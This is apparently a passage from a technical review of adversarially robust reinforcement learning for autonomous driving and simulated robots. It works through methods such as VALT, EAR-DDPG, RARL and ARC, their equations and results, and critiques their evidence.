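A false image that sends the car straight on is worth −2 to the attacker, because going straight is worth 2 to the car. For this to hold over a whole drive, $Q$ has to allow for later attacks as well. The critic therefore has to satisfy

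$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{\hat s'} \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s')}\,Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The attacker's Bellman equation is $A(s,\hat s) = \mathbb{E}[-r + \gamma \max_{\hat s'} A(s',\hat s')]$. Replacing $A$ with the negative expected Q-value and multiplying both sides by −1 gives the policy's equation, with a reward instead of a cost and a minimum instead of a maximum. Repeated updates of either equation converge to a single solution, as with WocaR-RL's worst-attack critic, and the two solutions differ only in sign. Nakanishi and colleagues prove this for a fixed policy and conclude that the attacker does not need its own critic or simulation steps.

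The proof considers only attacker values that have the form of a negative expected Q-value. The authors reply that the attacker's true solution always has this form, so the restriction does not exclude it.

### A penalty in place of a hard budget

In the last equation the attacker always picks the single worst observation. VALT uses a softer attacker, which draws its observation from a probability distribution $\nu$ and incurs a penalty when $\nu$ differs from a reference distribution $p$. If $V_i$ is the value of what the policy does after seeing observation $i$, the attacker minimises

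$$\sum_i \nu_i V_i + \beta \sum_i \nu_i \log\frac{\nu_i}{p_i}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the minimum requires the derivative with respect to each $\nu_i$ to equal the same constant:

$$V_i + \beta\left(\log\frac{\nu_i}{p_i} + 1\right) = \text{constant}.$$

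Solving for $\nu_i$ and rescaling gives the attack distribution, and putting it back into the objective gives the soft worst value:

$$\nu_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-V_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-V_j/\beta}}, \qquad V_{\text{soft}} = -\beta \log \sum_j p_j\, e^{-V_j/\beta}.$$

Suppose three observations are equally likely under $p$ and lead the car to actions worth 8, 7.5 and 2. With $\beta = 2$, the attacker shows them with probabilities of about 4%, 6% and 90%. The soft worst value is 3.98, between the mean of 5.83 and the minimum of 2. It rises to 5.44 with $\beta = 10$ and falls to 2.55 with $\beta = 0.5$.

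The VALT experiments still have a hard budget, because $p$ is uniform over all observations within $\varepsilon$ of the true one and any observation outside that range would make the penalty infinite. Within the range, the penalty limits how consistently the attacker can pick the worst observation. A bell-shaped $p$ would have no sharp cutoff, which suits ordinary sensor noise better.

The 3.98 is the sum of 2.58, the average value left to the car, and 1.40, the attacker's penalty. The printed training target averages only the values, so it would use 2.58. The convergence proof covers the version that includes the penalty and does not apply to the printed target. If the lowest value rises from 2 to 2.1, the attacker also moves some probability to the other observations, and the average rises by 0.116. Even after discounting by 0.9, this is more than the original change of 0.1. With a KL penalty,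 however, VALT holds its attacker fixed between periodic retrainings. While the attacker is fixed, the target is an ordinary average and the updates converge.

### Two ways to produce the attack

VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate the attack distribution above. The network takes a true state from the replay memory and outputs a false one, and it learns to lower the value the critic assigns to the policy's response while keeping its outputs varied. Every 1,000 or 2,000 steps, the program retrains this network from scratch, which Nakanishi and colleagues believe keeps it from settling on a mediocre attack. Their penalty weights, from 2 to 8, are small relative to typical discounted returns of around 300 to 500, so the attacker strongly favors the most damaging observations. With a weight of 4, an observation that lowers the value by 20 points more than another is about 150 times as likely.

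VALT-EPS needs no attacker network. With probability $\kappa$ it uses the worst observation that two steps of projected gradient descent find, and otherwise it draws one at random from the permitted range. In the three-observation example, $\kappa = 0.5$ gives a value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5.83 = 3.92. The mixture approximates the best attack under a different divergence penalty. That attack puts a sharp peak of probability on the worst case and spreads the rest almost evenly. Training raises $\kappa$ from 0 to 1, so by the end VALT-EPS always uses the worst observation found.

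Both versions then show the false observations to the actor and adjust it so that its action has a high value in the true state. Unlike the action penalty, this can teach a car to leave more room whenever an image might hide a pedestrian. The paper proves that each such step improves the policy against a fixed attacker, assuming that the new policy can match an ideal distribution of actions in every true state. No policy can do that if the attacker makes two states that require different actions look identical.

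Both versions go back to a 2024 preprint from the same group, *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*. In the preprint, the forerunner of VALT-SOFT drew 64 false observations from normally distributed noise and picked one using the exponential weights above. This attack needs no attacker network or gradients and runs in parallel. According to the preprint, such sampling may miss the worst case when the input is as large as an image.

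The preprint also shows that robustness depends closely on the attacker assumed in training. The sampling version, trained with a penalty weight of 4, matched or beat SAC with Zhang and colleagues' action penalty on all four robots when attackers had weights from 4 to 2,048. Against stronger attackers, with weights between 0 and 1, it did worse than this baseline on Hopper.

### Results on four simulated robots

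Nakanishi and colleagues tested VALT on Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant with the budgets used in earlier work. The attacks were random noise, MAD, robust Sarsa, projected gradient descent on the policy's own critic, and PPO and SAC versions of the learned attackers from ATLA and PA-AD. They ran about 70 training runs to find strong PPO attackers and four for each kind of SAC attacker. They trained each policy with eight random seeds and reported the median run's average score over 20 episodes.

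SAC-PPO, built for a direct comparison, alternates between a SAC policy and a PPO attacker. SAC, SAC with the action penalty and both versions of VALT used 1 million steps on Half-Cheetah, 0.5 million on Hopper, 1.5 million on Walker2d and 3 million on Ant. SAC-PPO used 5 million more steps than these on every task except Ant, where it used 10 million more.

| Task and budget | Return | SAC | Action penalty | SAC-PPO | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
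|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, 0.15 | clean | 10,985 | 6,350 | 7,487 | 6,027 | 5,881 |
| | lowest | −51 | 2,026 | 1,823 | 4,647 | 3,584 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | clean | 3,199 | 3,237 | 3,359 | 3,297 | 3,228 |
| | lowest | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,198 | 3,212 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | clean | 5,866 | 5,840 | 3,493 | 5,901 | 5,604 |
| | lowest | 337 | 5,180 | 1,343 | 3,442 | 4,981 |
| Ant, 0.15 | clean | 6,583 | 6,790 | 6,351 | 6,332 | 6,719 |
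| | lowest | −1,953 | 68 | −354 | 1,487 | 2,757 |

VALT's clearest success is on Half-Cheetah, where VALT-EPS also beat every PPO-based method, including ATLA, which scored 3,504 after 10 million steps. However, VALT-EPS's clean return was 45% lower than plain SAC's. Hopper is a weak test of robustness because plain SAC already lost only 7% under its worst attack. On Walker2d, the simpler action penalty did better than either version of VALT. On Ant, VALT-SOFT was the most robust off-policy method, scoring 2,757 after 3 million steps, but PPO with the action penalty reached 3,196 after 10 million.

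SAC-PPO was less robust than VALT on most tasks despite its extra steps. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that alternating training has to find a sharp saddle point, where neither the agent nor the attacker can improve, and that a softer attacker makes this point easier to find.

Using the agent's own critic as the attacker reduces simulation steps more than computing time. On the same type of graphics card, training on Half-Cheetah took 4.2 hours with plain SAC, 9.7 with VALT-EPS, 10.1 with VALT-SOFT and 13.5 with SAC-PPO. Training on Ant took 12.8 hours with plain SAC, about 30 with either version of VALT and 48 with SAC-PPO.

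### Where the training breaks down

VALT can also include the action penalty, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Without it, VALT-SOFT's clean return on Ant dropped from 6,719 to 3,293 and its lowest return from 2,757 to 74. The authors suggest that an attacker that has to produce 111 numbers can learn only if the policy it attacks is fairly smooth. On Walker2d, however, the penalty cut VALT-EPS's lowest return from 3,442 to 323. The main results use whichever setting was more robust in these same tests, so they somewhat overstate VALT's robustness, although the authors mostly gave SAC-PPO the same advantage.

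Training collapses if the actor never sees the false observations. Without them, VALT-EPS earned a clean return of 3 on Ant. The attacker keeps finding observations that the policy has not learned to handle, and the value estimates probably keep falling. A SAC version of WocaR-RL failed in a similar way on all four tasks as the budget grew. Nakanishi and colleagues tried two ways of adding the worst-attack critic to the actor's training, and they also tried tighter bounds on the policy's output, but none of these changes worked. The SAC versions were their own adaptations of WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues had originally trained with PPO for continuous actions.

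The policy also has to collect its experience under disturbance. VALT-SOFT applies its attacker on half of the steps, or on all of them for Half-Cheetah, while VALT-EPS uses random noise because gradient steps at every move would take too long. When VALT-SOFT collected its experience on Ant without any attack, its lowest return fell from 2,757 to 40. Although VALT needs no extra steps for the attacker, the policy must act on false observations while it collects experience. This poses little problem in a simulator, but learning on a real road would require feeding a moving car false sensor data.

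Too much disturbance early in training also causes problems. When the attacker was active on every step from the start, three of eight training runs on Ant got stuck in poor policies, compared with two of eight in the usual setting. The median run's score does not show these failures. Gradually lowering the penalty weight from 1,000 to 4 made all eight runs stable and gave a lowest return of 3,022, slightly above the main result.

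None of the paper's tasks involves driving, camera images or discrete actions, and the paper only outlines a possible algorithm for discrete actions. A VALT-SOFT attacker for the Kyoto pedestrian task would have to output 28,224 pixel values, and the paper predicts that training an attacker on images would be difficult. VALT-EPS looks more practical for this task because it needs only gradients.

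### Perturbing the action instead

A critic can also generate attacks on the controls. In action-robust DDPG (AR-DDPG), the policy chooses an action $a$, an adversary chooses $\bar a$, and the simulator carries out the mixture

$$a_m = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a .$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and steering ranges from 9° left to 9° right. If the policy steers 9° left and the adversary steers 9° right, the car steers 7.2° left. The policy receives accurate observations, but the car does not carry out its actions exactly. AR-DDPG trains the adversary as a second actor network against the same critic, which takes time. Updating the adversary less often saves time but usually makes the policy less robust.

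Kim and Shibuya (2026), in *Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization*, remove the second network. Their EAR-DDPG (efficient action-robust DDPG) looks for the harmful action by minimising $Q(s,(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a)$ at each state. It tries only the extreme actions, where every control is at one end of its range. Three controls give eight such combinations, which the program evaluates in parallel. The number doubles with each additional control, so a robot with 20 motors would need more than a million evaluations at each state.

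The extremes are enough if the critic is nearly linear over the small range that the adversary can reach. Near an action in the middle of its range, the paper treats the critic as convex (bowl-shaped) and argues that the minimum must therefore lie at an extreme. But a convex function can have its minimum in between, as $x^2$ does at 0 on the interval from −1 to 1. The argument would work if the critic were concave (hill-shaped), as one would expect around an action that the actor chose for its high value. The method is therefore more plausible than the paper's explanation of it.

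Kim and Shibuya tested EAR-DDPG on Hopper with $\alpha = 0.1$, varying the robot's body mass from 0.1 to 2.1 times its normal value. EAR-DDPG took 3.69 seconds per 1,000 training steps. AR-DDPG took 6.54 seconds when it updated both actors equally often and 3.67 seconds when it updated the policy ten times per adversary update. Over a million steps, EAR-DDPG would save about 47 minutes compared with the equal-update version. The two had nearly the same returns across the range of masses, but the three-page abstract shows these only as heatmaps for this one robot. Kim and Shibuya also didn't test the policies against an adversary that disturbs their actions.

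### When the critic is wrong

VALT and EAR-DDPG both depend on the critic they are training. If the critic overrates a dangerous action, the attack targets that action less often or not at all, and the policy may not learn to guard against it. Suppose the critic in the three-observation example values going straight at 7.6 instead of 2. The soft worst value becomes 7.69 instead of 3.98, and the attacker shows the dangerous observation 35% of the time instead of 90%. An attacker that always chose the lowest estimate would never show the dangerous observation, because the critic rates steering right lower, at 7.5.

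Training corrects some of the critic's errors. If the critic underrates a harmless action, the attack leads the policy to take it, and the experience raises the estimate. If the critic rates a dangerous action highest, the car chooses it on clean images and soon crashes, which lowers the estimate. An error about an action ranked in the middle can last longer, because neither the policy nor the attacker favours that action. Random exploration, a soft attacker or noisy observations during data collection can still uncover the error, because they sometimes make the car take that action. Such errors may partly explain why VALT did so badly when it collected experience without disturbances.

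The symmetry theorem shows that the correct critic is also the correct attacker, but it does not cover how much damage an incorrect critic does, so the circularity remains. Like TD3, SAC uses the lower of two critics' estimates, but this cannot help when both make the same mistake. Resetting the attacker improves its search of the critic but does not change the critic itself.

The best reply from Nakanishi and colleagues is their evaluation, because the learned attackers and robust Sarsa learn from the rewards that the finished policy actually earns. If the critic had missed the worst attacks, these attackers should have found them. No attack did more damage than gradient descent on the policy's own critic in four of the eight combinations of task and VALT version, but a learned attacker did in the other four. For VALT-EPS on Walker2d, the return was 4,777 under the critic attack and 3,442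 under PA-AD. Nakanishi and colleagues call the critic a reliable indicator of worst-case performance in white-box settings, which is too strong because it missed the most harmful attack in half of the combinations.

Training the critic under attack seems to make it more informative. When Nakanishi and colleagues left the attacker out of the critic's targets on Ant but kept the rest of the training the same, ATLA's attacker replaced the critic attack as the most damaging. The lowest return also fell, from 1,487 to 1,155 for VALT-EPS and from 2,757 to 1,398 for VALT-SOFT.

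Kim and Shibuya do not discuss errors in the critic. Their adversary is less vulnerable to these errors than one that falsifies observations, because with $\alpha = 0.1$ it can shift an action by at most a tenth of its full range, and the critic was probably trained on similar actions. A false observation can make the policy choose an entirely different action, which may be rare in the critic's training data.

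## Opponents that take the controls or share the road

An attack computed from the car's own critic, as in VALT or EAR-DDPG, inherits the critic's errors, whereas an opponent that acts inside the simulator observes how its actions actually affect the car. Such an opponent can push the car, briefly take over the steering, or drive another vehicle on the same road, all without tampering with the sensors.

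### A game over the forces on the car

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. If a real road is more slippery than the simulated one, the car moves as though something had pushed it. They therefore train a second network to do the pushing. The driver's policy $\mu$ chooses an action $a_t$ and the opponent's policy $\nu$ chooses a disturbance $d_t$, and both see the true state:

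$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,d_t)\Big].$$

The game is zero-sum because the opponent receives $-r$ whenever the driver receives $r$. The driver and the opponent take turns training. ATLA later used the same alternating training with an opponent that falsifies the agent's observations.

The game is meant to train a driver with a high conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction of drives. If eight of ten drives return 10 and the others return 4 and 2, the overall average is 8.6, but the average of the worst fifth is 3. An opponent makes such bad drives common enough to learn from, and the limit on its force determines how bad they get. A limit of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, while a very high limit means the driver can never succeed and learns nothing.

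Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task on simulated robots. Their policies coped better with changed mass and friction than ordinary ones, but none of the tasks involved driving. They compared the simplest version of the game to a pupil and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car, and a later driving experiment used nearly this arrangement.

### Ten value estimates and one steering wheel

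In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained a driving policy on a speedway in the racing simulator TORCS. The policy took four stacked colour images as input and chose among nine combinations of steering and acceleration. An opponent with the same nine actions took full control of the car for one step after every ten steps by the policy. They added the opponent only after 550,000 training steps, because the policy never earned any reward when an opponent was present from the start.

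When the opponent is about to take over for $n$ steps, the driver's learning target includes the rewards from those steps:

$$y = r_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^{n+1}\max_a Q_P(s_{t+n+1},a).$$

An action that leaves the car right beside the wall gets a low value if the opponent tends to drive the car into the wall on its turn.

Pan and colleagues argue that expected reward alone gives neither side enough reason to care about rare disasters, so they add a measure of uncertainty. Driver and opponent each have a DQN with $k=10$ output heads. All ten heads share the layers that reduce the images to 512 numbers, and each head turns these numbers into its own set of Q-values. The heads train on different random selections of the stored transitions, so they tend to disagree where data are scarce. The variance of their estimates is

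$$\mathrm{Var}_k[Q(s,a)] = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\big(Q^i(s,a)-\tilde Q(s,a)\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde Q$ is their mean. The driver subtracts this variance when it scores an action, and the opponent adds it:

$$\hat Q_P = Q_P - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k[Q_P], \qquad \hat Q_A = Q_A + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k[Q_A], \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

Suppose four heads value steering left at 12, 4, 12 and 4, and all four value steering right at 7.5. Left has the higher mean, 8, but its variance of 16 lowers its score to 6.4, so the driver steers right. For the opponent, variance raises the score, so an action with a mean value of −8 and the same variance scores −6.4.

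According to the paper, the trained car chooses actions by the mean of the heads. Taken literally, this means the car drops the variance penalty after training, so the driver's caution would have affected only the experience it learned from.

The reward is deliberately lopsided. As long as the car is neither stuck nor damaged, it earns

$$r = 0.025\,v\left(\cos\alpha - |\sin\alpha| - \frac{2p}{w}\right),$$

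where $v$ is its speed, $\alpha$ the angle between its motion and the road, $p$ its distance from the centre line and $w$ the width of the road. Driving along the very edge of the road earns nothing. A stuck or damaged car gets −2.5 instead. At a speed of 20 in the formula's units, perfect driving earns 0.5 per step, so one step of damage cancels five perfect ones. In the Kyoto pedestrian task, by contrast, a collision only stopped the rewards.

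### What disagreement reveals and what it misses

The variance that Pan and colleagues call risk mostly measures a lack of experience. Suppose a car skids off an icy bend half the time and has driven it thousands of times. All ten heads will have learned the average outcome, so their predictions will be similar and the variance will be small, although the bend is dangerous. A harmless stretch that the car has rarely driven can produce a large variance.

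Disagreement can still expose some value errors. An accidental bump in one head's estimates is unlikely to appear in all ten, so the penalty steers the driver away from actions that only a few heads overrate. How much of the error it exposes follows from an identity. If $q$ is the true value of an action, then

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (Q^i-q)^2 = (\tilde Q-q)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_k[Q].$$

The variance measures only how much the heads disagree, so it misses any error they share. If three heads predict 7, 8 and 9 for driving straight at a pedestrian, and the true value is 2, the average squared error is 36.7 but the variance is only 0.67. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is less than 0.1, although the average prediction is 6 points too high.

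The network's design makes shared errors likely. If the common layers fail to distinguish a grey barrier from a grey road, all ten heads receive the same 512 numbers with and without the barrier. Ten separate networks would make the same mistake less often, but they would take more computation to train and would still learn from the same stored drives. A false camera image that corrupts the output of the common layers would also shift all the heads together.

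The opponent partly makes up for this weakness. Its variance bonus does not reward it for finding errors that all heads share, but its basic reward comes from the simulator. If it happens to steer into the barrier, the crash lowers the driver's target for the preceding step, whatever the heads predicted.

### Crashes on the speedway

The table gives the average catastrophe reward per episode, which is 0 if the car never gets stuck or damaged. In the tests with disturbances, either a random action or a trained opponent's action replaced the driving policy's action for one step in every eleven.

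| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random disturbances | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, random disturbances, variance penalty | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, trained opponent | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, trained opponent, variance terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

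These figures are not crash rates. Plain DQN's −4.0 is worse than a single penalty of −2.5, so an episode can include more than one penalty. Pan and colleagues also describe the numbers as best averages, which may overstate every method's performance.

Against a trained opponent, the variance penalty barely helped a driver that had trained with random disturbances. For a driver that had trained against such an opponent, adding the variance terms cut the loss from 1.0 to 0.1. A plausible reason is that crashing on the speedway takes many steps in the same direction. Random actions largely cancel out, while the opponent kept steering a plain DQN car to the right until it hit the wall. But the experiment added the driver's penalty and the opponent's bonus together, so it cannot show which of them produced the gain. The paper also doesn't describe training a new opponent against each finished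 driver, the kind of test that exposed weaknesses in ATLA.

### Why a purely hostile opponent teaches badly

Making the opponent hostile has a drawback that the speedway results do not show. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car to keep or change lanes while an opponent added disturbances to its steering and acceleration. The disturbances could reach 4° of steering and 0.6 m/s² of acceleration, which is 20% of the car's own limits.

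In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best choice is almost always the largest disturbance. Training against it made some drivers too cautious to drive well, while others failed so often early in training that they never recovered. Drivers also overfitted to the constant maximum push because it was predictable. For example, a driver that is always pushed 4° to the left can learn to always steer 4° to the right, and will veer off when the push stops.

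Ma and colleagues therefore made the game semi-competitive. The opponent's reward becomes $r_2 = -r_1 + r_c$, where $r_1$ is the driver's reward and $r_c$ gives the opponent 3 points for each of the two disturbances that stays below its limit. A disturbance just under the limit earns as much as a tiny one, but the expected bonus changes smoothly because the opponent draws its disturbances from a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1°, a steering disturbance that averages 4° earns 1.5 points on average, and one that averages 2° earns 2.9.

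Suppose a beginner loses 5 points from either push. The opponent then earns 7.9 for the gentle push and 6.5 for the strong one, so it chooses the gentle one, which gives the beginner a better chance of recovering. Once the driver can handle the gentle push without loss, the opponent earns only 2.9 for it and switches to the strong one.

The researchers combined each reward scheme with two training methods, Pinto and colleagues' alternation and neural fictitious self-play. The latter trains each side against an average of the other's past behaviour instead of its latest policy, which makes it harder for either side to specialise against a single opponent.

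The researchers ran each finished policy 500 times per test. The policy trained through semi-competitive self-play had no collisions under random disturbances or against a new opponent trained to defeat it. Its average reward against that opponent stayed near 400, while an ordinary policy's performance fell rapidly as the opponent learned. In two further tests, the researchers limited how fast the steering could change, to imitate a real test vehicle, and varied the distance between the axles. In these tests, the self-play policy was safer than the ordinary policy but earned slightly less reward. Most of the other adversarially trained policies were less safe and less efficient than the ordinary one.

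This is a useful warning, but the positive result rests on little evidence. The paper describes only one trained network per method, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The ordinary policy was trained without disturbances, and no policy was trained on random ones, so the comparison cannot show that the opponent needed to learn. The road was also empty, and "collision" meant leaving the road.

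### A lead car that brakes at the wrong moment

Other drivers cause many of the dangers on a real road. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) has the opponent drive the car just ahead of the policy under test on a straight highway. The policy controls only its car's accelerator and brake, and should stay two seconds behind. The opponent's reward is $\min(1/t_h, 100)$, where the headway $t_h$ is the time the policy's car would need to cover the gap at its current speed. The opponent earns 0.5 at a safe headway of 2 seconds and 2 at half a second.

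An unrestricted opponent could cause crashes that no driver could avoid, and we would learn nothing about the follower from them. Kuutti and colleagues therefore limited the lead car's acceleration to between −6 and 2 m/s² and its speed to, for instance, between 12 and 30 m/s. A rough calculation supports these limits. Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s, 60 metres apart, when the lead car brakes as hard as it can to 12 m/s. On the most slippery road in the tests, the follower can brake at about 3.9 m/s². If it reacts at once, it loses only about 14 of the 60 metres.

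They tested two followers, one that had learned by reinforcement learning and one that had learned to imitate the simulator's built-in driver. In 50,000 episodes each, the imitator crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement learner 16 times. Neither had crashed in ten hours of ordinary simulated driving, where the imitator had looked safer, with a minimum headway of 1.74 seconds compared with the reinforcement learner's 1.11. The opponents had found a flaw in the imitator, which kept accelerating to close any gap of more than two seconds, even if the car ahead was already braking.

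*ARC* (adversarially robust control; Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) then used such opponents to make the imitator more robust. The lead car trains to minimise its policy loss, and the follower, which has no reward of its own, trains to maximise the same loss. The lead car observes the follower's action, so the gradient can pass through the lead car's network to the follower's. The signal is indirect because it teaches the follower to act so that the lead car becomes less likely to repeat moves that worked. Whether that makes the follower safer has to be tested.

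The follower also minimises a distillation loss, which penalises departures from what the original imitator would have done:

$$L_P = -L_{\pi^A} + \lambda\,\lVert a^P - a^{IL}\rVert .$$

Here $L_{\pi^A}$ is the opponent's loss, and $a^P$ and $a^{IL}$ are the actions of the new and the original follower. ARC trains the follower against up to 50 opponents, each learning separately, in parallel simulations to prevent overfitting to one style of attack.

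The last column of the table gives the average number of crashes while a new opponent trained against the finished follower for 2,500 episodes.

| Follower | Average headway | Crashes in ordinary traffic | Crashes with new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitator | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
| Fixed opponent, no distillation | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed opponent | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| 1 learning opponent | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 |
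| 5 learning opponents | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 |
| 10 learning opponents | 1.99 s | 0 | 224 |
| 25 learning opponents | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 learning opponents | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 |

Training against a single opponent made the follower more vulnerable. Training against 25 cut crashes by 90% and hardly changed how it drove in ordinary traffic. The result with 50 was worse than with 25, probably because the opponents shared 2,500 training episodes, which left only 50 for each.

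The follower without distillation never crashed, so it would rank first on crash count alone. It avoided crashes by hardly following, staying an average of 585 metres behind.

Kuutti and colleagues give good evidence that a varied group of opponents can repair a weak policy. They give less evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning, because ARC started from the imitator. In the earlier paper's test with the same speed limits and number of episodes, the reinforcement-learned follower, which had no adversarial training, never crashed, while ARC's best useful follower still crashed 78 times.

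### Trained opponents in 2025 and 2026

The original zero-sum game is still used for vehicle control. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to small aircraft, using PPO to train both sides in turn. In *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, Lee and Lee (2025) trained a controller for a simulated four-rotor drone against an opponent that pushes the drone around. In random winds of up to 20 m/s, the controller's average score on one flight path was −5.0, against 0.2 for both DDPG and SAC (lower is better). In winds of up to 5 m/s, DDPG stayed closer to the path, with an average error of 13 centimetres against 17 for the new controller. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the other controllers trained only in winds of up to 5 m/s, having failed to learn in stronger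 ones.

Researchers have also tried other ways to restrain the opponent. In *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026), the opponent maximises the driver's total cost divided by the total squared size of its own disturbances. A disturbance of size 1 that causes a cost of 10 scores 10, while one of size 2 that causes a cost of 20 scores 5. This method did about as well as the zero-sum game on a simple simulated robot arm, and gave lower and steadier costs on a harder pushing task. But if the task has a cost even without disturbances, the score grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks, so the opponent may do best by hardly disturbing anything. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also criticises zero-sum rewards, in the setting of attacks on a car's sensors.

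Opponents in traffic have become more realistic because many now start from recorded drives. *Adv-BMT* (2025) adds generated collisions to recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and trains a TD3 driver on the result. It reports better driving in 100 unmodified scenes and in 100 with added collisions, although its own generator also produced the test collisions. In its open-loop version, the opponents react to the recorded car's route, so they do not adapt as the driver improves. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), they do adapt, because the method alternates between generating hostile versions of 500 recorded Waymo scenarios and training the driver in them. An expert steps in at dangerous moments during training, but the finished policy drives without that help.

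The old problem of the overly strong opponent returns in such traffic. A car that shoots out of a blind spot may leave the driver no way to avoid a crash. Every action then ends in the same large penalty, so the driver cannot learn which one was better and may simply become timid. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, accept only scenarios $\phi$ that some policy could survive:

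$$\min_{\phi} J(\pi,\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\phi) \ge \delta_{\text{safe}},$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi$ the current driver and $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ a minimum level of safety. Simple limits on speed and braking made crashes avoidable behind a single lead car, but no such rule covers a busy junction. Mei and colleagues instead fine-tune the scenario generator on preferences that they construct with a rule-based expert driver. A second network predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scenario, so that training can concentrate on those that match its ability.

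In their simulations on Waymo data, this reduced the number of training steps by up to 40.6%, with fewer collisions and more completed routes in both normal and hostile traffic. However, how well the method identifies solvable scenarios depends on the skill of the rule-based expert. If the expert cannot handle an emergency that a better driver could survive, the generator may learn to leave out the situations in which the policy has most to learn.

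## Highway policies trained under sensor attack

A sensor attacker falsifies the data a car receives about the traffic around it, whereas hostile drivers change the traffic itself. In most studies of such attacks on driving decisions, the policy receives a short list of numbers, typically the distances and speeds of the six nearest vehicles, rather than a camera image as in the Kyoto pedestrian task. These policies train faster, but the results are weak evidence about the effects of perturbed pixels.

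### A game over four speed readings

Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, study a car that follows another. Four sources report the leading car's speed: the follower's camera, its radar, a radio message from the leading car and a sensor beside the road. The follower combines them into a weighted average,

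$$\hat v = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k\,(z_k + a_k), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1, \qquad |a_k| < \tau_k,$$

where $z_k$ is a reading and $a_k$ the false amount that the attacker adds to it. The policy's action is the choice of weights. A fixed rule then moves the car's speed towards the estimate.

In the simulations, the attacker can shift the camera's reading by up to 0.5 m/s, the radar's and the radio message's by up to 1 m/s each, and the roadside sensor's by up to 1.5 m/s. With equal weights, the estimate can be off by up to 1 m/s, and using only the camera would halve that error. Even 1 m/s matters because the fixed rule responds to speed but not to the gap, so a follower that drives 1 m/s too fast loses 10 metres of gap in ten seconds.

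The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's reward is the squared difference between the actual gap and the optimal safe gap. The attacker and the follower each use Q-learning with an LSTM, a recurrent network that summarises that player's recent actions and the recent spacing errors.

When the attacker could falsify only the radio message, normally the most accurate reading, the follower learned to rely more on the other readings. After 100 seconds the spacing error had almost vanished. When the attacker could falsify all four readings, the follower had no safe reading to rely on, and the error grew to nearly 10 metres. The learned weights still left a smaller error than fixed weights from a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy readings that allows for ordinary noise but not for an attacker.

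These results depend on the follower knowing its past spacing errors, which a car with a falsified radar may not know. Ferdowsi and colleagues also report only spacing, not collisions, and their attacker is not rewarded specifically for causing collisions. If the safe gap is 15 metres, the attacker earns the same reward for a gap of 5 metres as for one of 25 metres, although the larger gap only wastes road space.

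### Keeping the choice of lane steady

In a series of papers from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, the attacker at first tries to change the policy's decision as much as possible, rather than targeting the gap or the reward. *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy to keep its lane, move left or move right on a highway in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, while the simulator controls the car's speed. Its method, observation adversarial reinforcement learning (OARL), multiplies the 16 numbers the policy observes by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and adds an offset of at most 0.05.

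OARL finds the factor and the offset by Bayesian optimisation. After trying each pair, it fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to pick a next pair that looks promising or uncertain. The attack is black-box because it needs only the policy's outputs. The search maximises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the action probabilities with and without the perturbation. This divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

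Training then maximises the return while keeping this divergence, summed over the current and next states, below 0.0001 on average. A multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit, and training adjusts it automatically, as in the later proposal of Andam and colleagues. The critic's target subtracts the same penalty, so states where an attack could change the decision receive lower values. As in the Kyoto method, the car drives on clean observations throughout training, and the attack is used only to compute the updates.

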